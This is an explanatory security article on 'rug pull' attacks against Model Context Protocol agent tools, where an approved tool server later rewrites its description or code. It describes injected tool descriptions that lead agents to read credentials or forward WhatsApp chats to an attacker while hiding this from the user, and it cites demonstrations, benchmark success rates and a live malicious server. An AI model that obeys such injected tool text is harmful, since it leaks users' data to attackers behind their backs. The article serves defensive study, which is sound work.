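# Rug pulls: when an approved agent tool changes its definition or behaviour

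## What does a user approve when adding a tool server to an agent?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model can write text and take actions such as reading a file, querying a database or sending an email. It takes these actions through tools, which are functions that other software provides and the model can request. In a rug pull, an attacker offers a tool that behaves well until a user or company has approved it, then changes it so that it does harm.

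Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. A tool server is a program that offers tools over MCP. The client is the AI application that connects to it, shows the user any approval prompts, and passes information about the tools to the model. (The Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) calls the application the "host" and the connector inside it the "client", but people usually call the application itself the client.) MCP is now widely used. When it released a new version of the protocol in July, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits, the libraries programmers use to build clients and servers. The number of people behind those downloads is presumably far smaller, because automated systems download the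 same library repeatedly.

The term "rug pull" comes from cryptocurrency, where it means a fraud in which the promoters of a new coin collect investors' money and disappear. *MCP Security Notification* (Beurer-Kellner and Fischer, 2025), published on 1 April by the agent security company Invariant Labs, applied the term to MCP. It pointed out that some clients ask the user to approve a tool at installation, but a malicious server can rewrite the tool's description afterwards. In a similar account by Elena Cross, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the user approves a safe-looking tool on day one, and by day seven it has sent the user's API keys (secret codes that give programs access to a service) to an attacker. Both accounts concern a rewritten description, but a server can also become harmful while its descriptions stay the same, because the code behind them can change.

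### One connection, step by step

To add a tool server, a user first creates an entry for it in the client's configuration. For a local server, which runs on the user's own machine, the entry holds a launch command that downloads or starts the program. For a hosted server, which somebody else runs, it holds a web address. Microsoft's *Add and manage MCP servers in VS Code*, a guide to a code editor that can act as an MCP client, gives a sample configuration with one of each. The entry for GitHub's hosted server is an address, and the entry for a server that controls a web browser is the command `npx` followed by a package name. `npx` runs a JavaScript package, first fetching it from a public collection if the machine lacks it.

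Local and hosted servers carry different risks. Microsoft warns that a local server can run arbitrary code on the user's machine, so unless something confines it, it can reach the files the user can reach. Its code is on the user's disk, though, where somebody could inspect it. A hosted server has no such direct access to the machine, but it receives whatever the agent sends it and any account access the user grants it. Its operator can also replace the program at any time without changing anything on the user's machine. A hosted server typically serves many clients at once.

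Once the entry is in place, the client starts the local program or contacts the address. Its first useful request is `tools/list`, which it can send straight away because the July 2026 version of MCP dropped the formal handshake that earlier versions began with. The server returns a list of tool definitions, each giving a tool's name, description and inputs. The response also includes a hint about how long the client may keep its copy of the list before requesting it again. The example in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification page uses five minutes.

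Depending on the client, the user may see a list of tool names, or only a count of tools next to the server's name. The client gives the model more. It combines the definitions from all connected servers and places them in the model's context, the text that the model works from when it produces its next output, though some clients load less at first. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default gives the model the tools' names first and lets it search for the ones it needs, according to Anthropic's documentation. With either method, the model reads text that the user may never have looked at. Invariant Labs' notice focused on this difference between what the user and the model see. In its test of the coding agent Cursor in spring 2025, the confirmation dialog showed a simple tool name and left part of the input hidden.

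Then the user asks whether the Riverside branch is open on Sunday. The model produces a request to use the library tool with "Riverside" as the input. The client intercepts the request, asks the user for permission if it doesn't already have it, and sends the server a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and the input. The server runs its code and returns a result, usually text, which the client adds to the context so that the model can answer. If the server's tools change later, the server can send the client a list-changed notification, and the client normally fetches the definitions again. MCP's rules for this leave much unspecified.

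A user's approval of a tool is stored only in the client, if the client records the click at all, and does not appear in any `tools/list` or `tools/call` message. Under the 2025 specification's consent principles, users should understand what a tool does before authorising it, but the specification also states that MCP cannot enforce these principles at the protocol level. The developers of each client therefore decide what "approved" means.

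### What a tool definition contains

Tool definitions travel as JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. This one, for the imaginary library tool, is about as simple as a useful definition gets:

```json
{
  "name": "library_hours",
  "title": "Library opening hours",
  "description": "Look up when a library branch is open. Use this when the user asks about opening times.",
  "inputSchema": {
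    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "branch": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Name of the branch, such as Riverside"
      }
    },
    "required": ["branch"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
}
```

The `name` is the identifier that the client sends back in `tools/call`. It should be unique within one server, but two servers can both offer a tool called `search`. The `title` is a label for people. The `description` explains what the tool does and when to use it, and the model relies on it to choose between tools. The `inputSchema` defines the inputs, here one required string called `branch`. Inputs can have their own descriptions, which the model also reads, so a server's author can write to the model there as well as in the `description` field.

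The `annotations` are claims about the tool's behaviour. For example, `readOnlyHint` is the claim that the tool only looks things up and changes nothing. The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, so a lot depends on the decision to trust a server.

A model can treat a tool's description as an instruction because it receives both in the same text. Before each step, the client combines its standing instructions, the conversation so far, the tool definitions and the results of earlier calls into one long text, which the model continues. Markers show where each part came from, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others, but nothing strictly separates text the model should obey from text it should only know about. Willison writes that language models "will trust anything that can send them convincing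 sounding tokens" (tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes).

Honest tools need their descriptions to influence the model, so making descriptions inert would not help. Even "Use this when the user asks about opening times" is an instruction. A comment in MCP's formal schema, reproduced at docs.rs, likens the description to a "hint" for the model. The specification also advises developers that if a server keeps shopping baskets for only 24 hours, the description of the tool that creates them should mention the limit so that the model can account for it. A malicious sentence in the same field would reach the model in the same way.

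A tool's description can influence the tool calls a model generates, but the client controls which of them run. According to Anthropic, Claude Code enforces permission rules itself rather than relying on the model to follow them. What runs therefore depends a good deal on what the user has set the client to allow.

### Adding a server, allowing a tool, allowing a call

A user who says "I approved it" may mean any of three decisions, and may easily believe that making one settled the others.

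A user who adds a server allows the client to start a program or contact an address. In VS Code and Claude Code, the user can make this decision before the client has fetched any tool definitions. VS Code normally asks whether the user trusts the server, in a dialog that links to the server's configuration, before starting it and discovering its tools. Claude Code can list a project's server as awaiting approval without having connected to it. At that point, the user can judge the server only by its launch command or web address and what they know about the publisher.

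Sometimes the client does not ask the user to approve the server. A software project can include its own MCP configuration, and Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that servers listed there can start without a separate prompt once the user has marked the project as trusted. Claude Code asks about a project's servers in an interactive session, but loads them without asking when it runs from a script, where it cannot show a prompt.

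Allowing a tool is a decision about one of the functions on the server's list, or about all of them together. It has two halves. A tool that the model may choose is "enabled", in the vocabulary of Microsoft's *Understand tools in AI agents*, but an enabled tool does not automatically have permission to run. For that, the client needs either a fresh answer from the user or a standing one. The software platform GitLab offers a clear example of standing permission in the settings for its own agent. A user can list particular tools by name, and those will run without a prompt from then on. Or the user can set the same option to `true`, which covers "all current and future tools" from that server. Someone who picks the second setting has approved tools that nobody has written yet. (GitLab advises it only for servers that the user trusts completely.)

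The narrower setting is safer, but it also identifies tools by name. Claude Code's permission rules do the same. One rule can allow a single tool, everything from one server, or all of a server's tools whose names begin with a prefix such as `get_`. The rule does not include the description that persuaded the user to allow `library_hours`, so it still matches if the server later attaches a different description to that name. This is trust on first use, which means accepting something at first contact without outside proof and relying on that decision afterwards.

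Allowing one call is the narrowest decision, and the only one the user makes with the actual inputs in view. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* tells users to review the tool's name and inputs, then approve a single use or choose a broader option. A user who reads the prompt carefully can notice that the agent is about to send a private file to a weather service, but the prompt cannot show what the server will do with an innocent-looking input after receiving it.

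A prompt to approve one call often also lets the user allow the tool for the rest of the session, or permanently. In GitLab's client, a session approval lapses when the user closes the editor, while an approval in the configuration file lasts until someone removes it. Microsoft advises users to choose one-time approval when unsure, and to save an approval only if they intend to permit matching calls in future. Many users will never see a prompt. VS Code has a mode that runs every call without confirmation, and VS Code also skips the prompts for a local server that runs in a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses the program can reach.

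### What can change after approval

Whichever of these decisions the user has made, it concerns something that other people can go on altering.

The most visible change is to the definition. The next `tools/list` request can return a new description, extra inputs, or new tools. MCP allows this by design, because honest developers add features and fix mistakes.

The code behind the definition can change while the definition stays the same. `library_hours` could keep giving correct opening times but start sending every question to a third party. On a hosted server, the operator can do this with one update, and the client receives no new text to compare with the old.

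With a local server, new code usually arrives as a package, a bundle that a developer publishes to an online index. The package relies on other packages, its dependencies, which often have different maintainers. A harmful release of any dependency can end up inside the server even if the server's author has done nothing wrong. Invariant Labs compared this risk to malicious uploads to the Python Package Index, the main public collection of Python software, a problem that long predates agents. The launch command in Microsoft's sample names the package but not its version, so it does not tie the user to the release they first ran.

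The launch command can also change. It is one line in a configuration file, and if a team keeps that file in its shared code, any colleague who can edit the code can make the line run a different program. Microsoft tells users to check such files, including for changes made by other people, before trusting a project. For a hosted server, the web address can change instead.

Finally, the server's owner can change. A developer may sell a package, hand the account to a volunteer, or let a web domain expire so that someone else can register it. At first, everything the client could check may stay the same, including the server's name, address and definitions. But the new owner can alter the server's definitions and code under the approval that the user gave to the previous owner.

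## How does a changed tool definition become an attack?

Unlike most changes that can follow an approval, a definition change involves only new text, not new code. The text can cause harm only after a model reads it and requests a tool call that the client then runs, so an attacker who rewrites a description relies on the user's own agent to do the damage.

### From a harmless listing to a harmful call

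Suppose an attacker runs the server behind the imaginary `library_hours` tool. At first the server returns the ordinary description of a tool for checking when a library branch is open. The user, or a reviewer at the user's company, finds nothing wrong with it and approves the tool. The client saves the approval under the name of the server or the tool.

Later the client sends `tools/list` again, perhaps after a restart or a list-changed notification. The server returns the same tool name with a longer description. It keeps the old sentences about opening times, then adds an instruction to read a file of saved passwords before each lookup and include the contents in the request. Unless the client compares the new definition with the old one, it passes the new text to the model as before. In a new conversation, the model has no copy of the earlier description, so nothing marks the instruction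 as an addition.

Then the user asks about Sunday. If the model follows the description, it requests the agent's file-reading tool, receives the passwords, and puts them into the `branch` input of a call to `library_hours`. The client runs both calls if the user's settings allow them. A hosted library server couldn't open that file itself, but the agent can because it works with the user's permissions. Security engineers call such an agent a "confused deputy", meaning a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority.

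The attack can fail at several points. The client might detect that the definition has changed and ask the user about it. The model might ignore the new instruction or warn the user. The user might refuse to let the agent open the password file. Researchers have tested different parts of this sequence, so success rates from different studies aren't directly comparable.

The attacker chooses when to change the definition, since the server composes its answer to every `tools/list` request. PolicyLayer's *MCP rug pull* (2026), a reference page from a company that sells controls on tool calls, mentions changes that take effect in the next session, after a certain number of calls, or on any other trigger the attacker picks. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists both a straight swap of descriptions after a security review and a gradual drift, in which each small change looks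 innocent and the changes are harmful only in combination.

Waiting to add a malicious instruction helps an attacker only if somebody reads the tool's description at the start. If a client shows users only tool names, the attacker could include the instruction from the first day and users would never see it. A later change gets past people who check only once, such as a company that reviews a server's definitions before letting its staff use it.

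### Why nobody has to call the altered tool

In the library example the model calls the altered tool, but an attack can work even if the model never calls it. The descriptions from all connected servers share one context, so a sentence in one description can influence how the model uses a tool from another server.

*Jumping the line* (2025), a post by the security research firm Trail of Bits, named this problem "line jumping" because the attacker's text reaches the model before the checks on tool calls. The firm wrote a tool that supposedly described the user's computer. Its description claimed that the computer ran an unusual operating system on which every command needed a certain prefix. The prefix actually let any account on the machine read and alter the files in the user's home folder. The description also listed questions, such as how much disk space was left, for which the model should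 apply the rule without calling the tool. The clients and models that Trail of Bits tested, including Claude Desktop, followed the instruction when they used other tools. The tool was malicious from the first connection, so this was not a rug pull, but a description that changes later reaches the model in the same way.

This weakens the safeguard MCP relies on most, the user's consent before a tool runs. If the model never requests the malicious tool, the user sees no prompt for it. The prompts that do appear are for tools from other servers, which the user may have good reason to trust. Even someone who refuses every call to the altered tool remains exposed while it is enabled, because the client still passes its description to the model. Clients that load descriptions on demand, as Claude Code does by default, reduce this exposure somewhat, because the model sees the altered description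 only when its search returns that tool.

### The WhatsApp demonstration

Six days after its notice on rug pulls, Invariant Labs demonstrated one from start to finish in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025). The agent in the demonstration was connected to two servers. One was `whatsapp-mcp`, a genuine server that let the agent read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The other belonged to the attacker and offered a single tool, `get_fact_of_the_day`, with a harmless one-line description about getting a random fact.

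The attacker's server used that description on its first launch, when the user approved the tool. On the second launch it returned the same tool name with a new description, and the client did not ask for approval again. In the new description, the attacker claimed that WhatsApp messages now had to go through a "proxy" phone number, and that the proxy needed a copy of the user's recent chats to confirm the user's identity. The attacker also asked the model not to bother the user with this detail.

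When the user next asked the agent to send a message, the agent addressed it to the attacker's number and attached the chats. The fact tool contributed only its description, and the two servers never communicated. WhatsApp's encryption did not help because the agent chose the recipient and sent the message from the user's own account. Invariant Labs pointed out that sandboxing the attacker's server would not have stopped the attack, which depended only on the agent following instructions.

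Cursor gave the user a chance to stop the message by showing a confirmation dialog, with a raw phone number as the recipient and what looked like the message "Hi". The stolen chats were out of view, far to the right of that word, and the dialog hid its scroll bar. A user who knew the friend's number by heart might have noticed the wrong number, but most people rely on their contact list.

Invariant Labs reported that it could extract the user's entire chat history "when in context", meaning whatever the agent had already fetched during the conversation. Its post does not give the number of attempts or the success rate, and the clients it used are now about twenty months old. The experiment was the first public demonstration that an attack using a changed definition could work from start to finish on popular software of the time.

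A second experiment in the same post helps explain why an attacker would want to control a tool's description rather than its results. The researchers sent the target a WhatsApp message containing similar instructions, with no malicious server involved, and the agent read it when it listed the user's chats. This also leaked the user's contacts, but the researchers had to adapt the text to its surroundings and found the attack slightly harder. They suggested that models may treat a tool's results as less authoritative than its description, perhaps because developers train them to.

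### Rashidi's eight techniques

The WhatsApp demonstration did not show whether the missing request for approval was a flaw in particular clients or something that MCP itself permitted. In July 2026, *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) examined what the protocol permits. Rashidi wrote a malicious server and a client that exchanged real MCP messages, without a language model, and tried eight techniques for getting an attacker's instructions into the data that a client would pass to a model.

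The techniques used five "surfaces", or places where a server can put text or influence it: the tool's description, its input schema, its name, its error messages, and a definition that changes after approval. For every technique, Rashidi recorded four yes-or-no results:

- whether the attacker's content arrived in the data meant for the model;
- whether it got past a simple keyword filter;
- whether it was invisible to a person reading the approval screen;
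- whether MCP forced the client to ask for approval again.

Only one of the eight techniques was a rug pull. The server offered a tool called `list_dir`, which listed the files in a folder. From the second `tools/list` request onwards, the tool's description also contained an instruction to read the user's cloud credentials and pass them to another tool. Its name and inputs stayed the same.

The altered text was in plain English, so a person who saw the new description could have read it. (A different technique hid its text in characters that do not display on screen.) Rashidi's filter also caught the rug pull. It flags a description that contains both a commanding phrase, such as "must", and a sensitive term, such as "credentials". The filter missed four of the other techniques, and it flagged none of the 25 ordinary descriptions he used as a check. The rug pull could still go unnoticed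 because MCP did not require the client to show anyone the new description.

Rashidi summarises this last point as re-approval forced in 0 of 8 cases, meaning that the protocol never required the client to ask the user again. In seven of those cases the definition did not change after approval, so there was nothing new to approve and the finding rests on `list_dir` alone.

Even that case is a finding about the protocol and the client that Rashidi wrote. A client asks for approval again if its programmers build in that check, whether or not MCP requires it. The experiment did not include Cursor, VS Code, Claude Desktop or any other commercial client, so "0 of 8" is not evidence that commercial clients failed the test. Rashidi writes that the results are not an audit of any shipping product, and that his counts are not attack success rates because he did not measure whether a model would follow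 the text.

He repeated the experiment with three Python libraries for building servers, two of which come from the same official development kit. All 32 results (eight techniques with four measurements each) were the same on all three, so a quirk in how one library manages tools is unlikely to have produced them. The repetition adds little to the finding on re-approval, because the client is responsible for asking the user and changing the server's library could not have altered that result. The client opened its sessions with a handshake that the July 2026 version of MCP dropped, so the experiment tested the protocol as it was before that release.

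### MCPSecBench's success rates

*MCPSECBENCH* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 types of attack on MCP systems, including a rug pull, using commercial software and live models. The February 2026 version reports results for Claude Desktop running Claude Opus 4.5, Cursor 2.3.29 in its automatic mode, and an OpenAI set-up running GPT-4.1. The researchers ran each attack 15 times on each system.

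For the rug pull, Yang and colleagues programmed a server to behave well during its first interactions, then turn malicious and extract sensitive data. They also repeated the attack with two added defences. MCIP-Guardian, designed for MCP, uses a second AI agent to judge tool calls, while Firewalled-Agentic-Networks relies mainly on fixed rules. The table gives their figures for the share of runs in which the rug pull succeeded.

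| Client | No added defence | With MCIP-Guardian | With Firewalled-Agentic-Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | 93.3% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI set-up | 73.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Cursor | 93.3% | 100% | 66.7% |

With 15 runs in each cell, a single run changes the success rate by 6.7 percentage points. The gap between 93.3% and 73.3% is only three runs, too few to rank the clients. The fall on Claude Desktop from 14 successes to none is too large to attribute to chance. But it may overstate the effect of the rule-based defence, because Claude Desktop explicitly refused only 60% of those attacks. The researchers class the other 40% as execution errors, where an attack fails for an unrelated technical reason.

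The researchers are not enthusiastic about either MCIP-Guardian or the rule-based system, and a defence that works on one client but fails on another is hard to recommend. In a separate count of detections, they report that MCIP-Guardian caught 4.4% of the rug pulls and the rule-based system caught 13.3%. They attribute part of the rise in refusals to the models themselves, which seemed better at recognising malicious requests when a defence was present.

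It is less clear that these figures measure a definition change. Yang and colleagues write that the server's behaviour turned malicious, but do not state that it sent the client a new description. The one refusal they reproduce suggests that it may not have. The test asked for a weather forecast for "README.md", and Claude declined, saying that README.md is a file name and not a city. Claude was objecting to the odd request rather than to a change in the tool's definition. If the server changed only its code, a client that asks for re-approval when a definition changes would not have asked.

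In these tests, an automated program operated the clients and handled their permission prompts, and a language model judged whether each attack had succeeded. The percentages therefore measure how often an agent went along with the attack when no person was watching. Newer models have since replaced the named ones, and GPT-4.1 was already fairly old when the paper appeared, so the rates are weak evidence of how well the same attack would work in December 2026.

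### Has a definition change harmed anyone?

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a changed tool definition harming a real victim. PolicyLayer searched in April and found working demonstrations and academic papers, but no named victim. Since then, one malicious server of this kind has been found in circulation.

*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes that server, which Pillar Security discovered in August. It was named `productivity-suite` and offered two tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it. The server counted each client's tool calls and, after the third, changed its responses to `tools/list` and to a related request for ready-made prompts. A reviewer who tried each tool once would therefore have seen nothing wrong. The changed responses instructed the agent to look for login keys, cloud credentials and the machine's command history, and to hide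 this from the user. Pillar's researchers triggered the change on the live server with harmless requests, and the responses matched the server's published source code.

The person behind it tried to spread the server through GitHub. On 10 August, a single account submitted 23 pull requests (proposed changes) to unrelated projects within 74 minutes. Seventeen of them would have added the malicious server's address to an MCP configuration. If a project accepted the change, anyone who opened it with a client that trusted its configuration could have connected to the server without choosing to.

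These attempts seem to have failed. When Fogel reviewed the pull requests, the projects' owners had merged none of them through GitHub, 19 were closed and four were still open. He reports no victims. Deadbugz went beyond a laboratory demonstration because somebody offered strangers a server with a delayed definition change, but no theft has been confirmed.

Attacks that have reached users through tool servers have relied on malicious code rather than changed tool definitions. In the case of `postmark-mcp`, a counterfeit email package, a code update secretly copied users' outgoing mail. The fake servers described in The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges and installed malware on Windows as soon as a client launched them, before the agent had called any tool. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub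 Rob You* (2026), summarising research by the security company Apiiro, reports that wallets linked to the malware had received about $49,900 since February. The attackers didn't need to influence a model or wait for an approval to become outdated, because the user had already agreed to run their program. Attackers who can persuade someone to install a local server therefore have an easier option than changing a definition, which may partly explain why attacks of that kind are rare in practice.

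The lack of confirmed victims is still weak evidence that there are none. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security study of tool servers reachable over the internet, notes that the research formalising rug pulls includes no large-scale measurements. A successful attack could also be hard to recognise afterwards. Invariant Labs observed that its server could have sent the malicious description only briefly, or only to chosen users, before switching back to the harmless one. The victim's records would show an approved WhatsApp tool sending a message. To find the cause, an investigator would need the malicious description, which is available only if the client or another program kept a copy.

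## Why does one approval keep counting after the tool has changed?

Saved approvals rely on trust on first use, a principle much older than AI agents. Its best-known example is SSH (Secure Shell), the protocol administrators use to log in to remote computers. SSH programs record what the user accepted more carefully than many agent clients do.

### How SSH remembers a server

An SSH server normally has a host key, a number that identifies it. An impostor can copy the number but can't use it, because only the real server holds the matching secret. On the first connection, however, the user's computer doesn't yet know which key is right. *The Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol Architecture* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006) describes two solutions. A central authority can certify which key belongs to which server, or the user's computer can accept the key unchecked the first time, save it with the server's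 name, and check that the server presents the same key at every later connection.

OpenSSH, a widely used SSH program, takes the second approach by default. According to its manual, as published by Arch Linux, it asks the user to confirm a new server's key and refuses to connect if a known server's key has changed. It then warns the user, in capital letters inside a box, that somebody may have redirected the connection, as Oracle's *Working With known_hosts* shows.

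The scheme has three parts: a decision at first contact, a record of what the user accepted, and a response if something different appears later. It works because the record includes the server's key. If SSH saved only the server's name, it would accept any impostor using that name.

Clients often base approval on a tool's name or the current session, and typically don't check the full definition again before each call, according to *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025), a proposal for adding signed tool definitions to the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) makes a similar point about servers, that admitting one means admitting every tool it lists, including tools it adds later. The MCP project wrote in March 2026 that most clients still treat installation as the sign that a server is trustworthy, and make no finer distinctions.

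Bhatt and colleagues sketch a fuller record. When the user approves a tool, the client saves its version number, its permissions and a digest of its definition (a short fingerprint that changes if the text does). If the same version later arrives with a different digest, the client logs possible tampering and asks the user to approve the tool again. It also asks again if the version is newer. If the version is older, the client's policy determines whether it allows the tool, warns the user or blocks it.

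### The time between checking and using

Security engineers call this kind of weakness "time of check to time of use". *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) defines it as a weakness in which a system checks a condition, assumes it still holds, and acts after it has changed. In the classic case, a program checks that a file is safe to open, and an attacker swaps the file before the program opens it. One standard remedy is to combine the check and the use into a single step, so nothing can change in between.

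Lilienthal and Hong looked for the problem in 66 agent tasks. In 56 of them, a later tool call relied on something an earlier call had read, such as a calendar, and that could have changed in the meantime. When they merged pairs of calls in one group of tasks, the average gap shrank from 1.7 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

When a user saves an approval, months can pass between the approval and the tool's use. The client can't close this gap by asking for approval at each use, because people save approvals to avoid deciding again. But it can compare the current definition with the approved one each time it fetches the tool list, before passing anything new to the model.

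There is little research on this. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, lists only two papers on gaps between checking something and using it in agents. One is Lilienthal and Hong's, and the other concerns web pages that change after an agent has planned what to do on them. Neither measures what happens to saved tool approvals.

### What the client attaches an approval to

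What the client saves at approval determines which later changes it can detect. The table compares four possible records, assuming the client checks the record every time and asks the user again if something doesn't match.

| What the client records | Changes it catches | Changes that pass unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Server name | A server with a new name | A new launch command or web address, new tools, rewritten definitions, new code |
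| Whole configuration entry | An edited launch command or web address | New tools, rewritten definitions, new code from the same source |
| Server name and tool name | A new or renamed tool | A new launch command or web address, a rewritten description or inputs, new code |
| Digest of each tool definition | A new tool, or any edit to the text the digest covers | A new launch command, web address or code, if the definitions stay the same |

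Like the permission settings of Claude Code and GitLab's agent, those of Cursor's command-line program identify tools by name. A bug report on Cursor's forum, *MCP tools in permissions allowlist are still prompting for approval every time*, reproduces a user's list, with entries such as `Mcp(serial:read)`. (The user was complaining that the program ignored the list and kept asking.)

A client needs both a digest of the definitions and a record of the configuration to catch changes to either, although the digest looks like the strictest of the four. An attacker who can edit the launch command could substitute a program that returns exactly the same definitions but does something harmful when it starts. Even together, the two records would miss new code on a hosted server or a change of owner.

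### MCPoison, a flaw that Cursor has fixed

Until July 2025, Cursor tied its approval of a server to the server's name. This created a security flaw, listed as CVE-2025-54136 in CVE, a public catalogue of known software flaws. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, describe how they found the flaw at the security company Check Point, which named it "MCPoison".

Cursor could read a software project's MCP configuration, which listed each server's name, launch command and arguments. When a user opened the project, Cursor asked them to approve any new server. The user approved a particular command, but Cursor recorded only the server's name.

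An attacker who could edit the shared project would first add an entry with a harmless command, such as one that prints text. After a colleague approved it, the attacker would replace the command but keep the entry's name. Cursor would run the new command without a prompt when the colleague next synchronised the project or reopened the editor, and again every time the colleague opened the project. A single approval could therefore give the attacker lasting access. Charikov and colleagues demonstrated this by taking remote control of a test machine.

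The attack changed the launch command, not a tool definition, and did not involve the model. The harmful program ran as soon as Cursor started it. According to MITRE's catalogue entry, *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), the attacker needed either permission to edit a shared project in which the victim had already approved a server, or the ability to write files on the victim's machine. A stranger would not usually have either, but a disgruntled colleague or someone who had stolen a colleague's password might.

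Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix in version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not specifically mention the flaw, so most of what is known about the fix comes from Check Point's own tests. In version 1.3, any change to a server's configuration, even an added space, triggered a new approval prompt, and the changed entry could not take effect until the user approved it.

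Because the client reacts to every edit, even a single space, it doesn't have to judge which edits matter. But the fix only covers changes to the configuration file. It would not have stopped Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration, which needed no change to that file, and it does not catch new releases of a package that the launch command names without a version.

The blogger Billieres found that Claude Code also recorded approval of a project server by name only and did not check the command again. By his account, Anthropic considered this acceptable because a user who has approved a project trusts its files. This argument has some merit, since a person who can edit a project can often hide harmful code elsewhere in it, and a developer will probably run that code eventually. But if a client asks about each server separately, users have good reason to think their answer applies to the server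 as it was when they were asked. Billieres proposed storing a digest of the command and its settings, and showing the user what had changed.

### What browsers and phones do about updates

Browser extensions and phone apps also receive new code long after the user has approved them. Users wouldn't tolerate a prompt for every update, so browsers and phones mainly prompt them when an update needs more permissions.

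Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, a technical document from the open-source project behind Chrome, describes how the browser handles extension updates. Chrome records every permission the user has granted to an extension. When an update arrives, Chrome compares the warnings for the new permissions with the warnings for those already granted. If the update requires more warnings, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts. Chrome doesn't ask the user about an update that changes only the code, or one that adds a permission it considers fairly harmless, such as storing data, or a permission that an existing one already implies.

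An honest developer can lose many users by asking for approval again. In *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions*, Maddock describes an update that needed one more permission. Chrome disabled the extension and asked users to approve the change, and 50,000 of them left within a few days, compared with about 700 uninstalls on an average day. Losses on that scale give developers a reason to avoid prompts, perhaps by requesting broad permissions at the start.

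Android prompts users less often because it sorts permissions into groups. Since version 6.0, according to the Android Open Source Project, apps have requested sensitive permissions while running instead of at installation. Once a user has granted one permission, a later update can obtain others from the same group without a prompt. For example, an app that could read text messages can gain permission to send them. Google justifies this by saying that too many prompts wear users out.

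Akanji, Egele and Stringhini (2026), in *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk*, measured how often updates make use of this. They compared successive versions of about 2.24 million apps and found that 17% had added a permission within a group they already used. The figure is based on what the apps requested, so it does not show how many people had granted the earlier permission and were affected. Tests on phones running Android 16 confirmed that the system still grants such additions silently. Akanji and colleagues also built an app that notifies the user when this happens. On one phone it recorded 23 cases in 96 days, about one every four days, which seems a bearable number of notifications.

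Agent clients can't copy these methods directly. Android and Chrome permissions come from a fixed list, and the system enforces them, so "more power" has a definite meaning. A tool definition is mostly free text, and its annotations are unverified claims, so a client can't reliably tell from a new definition whether the tool has become more powerful. It can ask the user to approve every change, as Cursor's fix does for configuration files, or try to judge which changes matter.

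### The case for trusting at first contact

Trust on first use takes little effort and needs no central authority, so a company can use it for an internal tool server that no outside body would certify. Ylonen and Lonvick accepted its weaknesses for SSH because they thought people would otherwise stay with older, less secure programs, and "no improvement in security is gained if the new solutions are not used". They expected to need it only until a widely used system for certifying keys emerged. Two decades later, OpenSSH still uses trust on first use by default.

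It also works well against part of the rug-pull problem, because an attacker who starts with a harmless definition has to replace it later, and a client that kept the original can detect the change.

Checking a tool's definition against a saved digest offers no protection if the first version was already harmful. The tool in Trail of Bits' line-jumping experiment contained its malicious instruction from the first connection, so a client that saved a digest of that definition would find a match every time.

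The comparison with SSH also has a limit, because a host key identifies a machine but doesn't describe what the machine does. Someone logging in to their employer's server mainly needs to know that they have reached the right one. Someone using a tool server may reach the right one and still be attacked by its operator. OpenSSH can let a server with a trusted key introduce its own replacement keys, so that routine replacements don't trigger a warning. If a client accepted new definitions from an approved tool server in the same way, a rug pull would pass without a prompt.

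## What does the Model Context Protocol require when a tool list changes?

MCP specifies how a client learns that a server's tools have changed and how long the client may rely on an old copy of the list. Neither the current revision of the specification, dated 28 July 2026, nor earlier revisions require the client to ask the user to approve the tools again after a change.

The 2025 Model Context Protocol specification follows a convention of internet standards for showing how strong each rule is. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks something that developers may skip only for a good reason, and MAY marks a free choice. The words have these meanings only when they appear in capitals, which matters for the specification's passages on consent.

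### The rules up to November 2025

Until the July revision, a server's tool list could change at any time while a client was connected. A server could declare `listChanged` to indicate that it would announce such changes, and it SHOULD then send a list-changed notification when its tools changed. The client could then send `tools/list` again, but did not have to. A server that had never declared `listChanged` had no duty to announce changes.

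To receive notifications from a hosted server, a client had to keep a connection open for a long time. *TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026), a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), the form in which people propose changes to MCP, states that many clients and servers had trouble supporting such connections. It also notes that a client had no way to know whether a server's list changed once a day or every second.

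Some servers deliberately changed their lists in the middle of a session, a series of requests that the server treats as belonging together. In *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, Alexander (2026) gives the example of a database server that added two tools, `query` and `list_tables`, to its list after the model called `connect_database`. The rules allowed this. However, a client would have had trouble telling it apart from the behaviour of Deadbugz, the malicious server that changed its definitions after a client's third tool call, because in both cases a tool call caused the list to change.

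Clients also differed in how long they kept a session open. According to Alexander, ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, while most desktop clients kept one from launch until the user quit. A tool list from one session might not be valid in the next, so a client had to fetch the list again each session to be sure it was current. How soon a changed definition reached the model therefore depended heavily on the user's client.

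### The wording on consent

The 2025 specification states that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", where "hosts" means clients. The "must" is in lower case, so it lacks the force of a capitalised MUST. The only capitalised instruction in that part of the specification is that developers SHOULD, among other things, build robust consent and authorisation into their applications.

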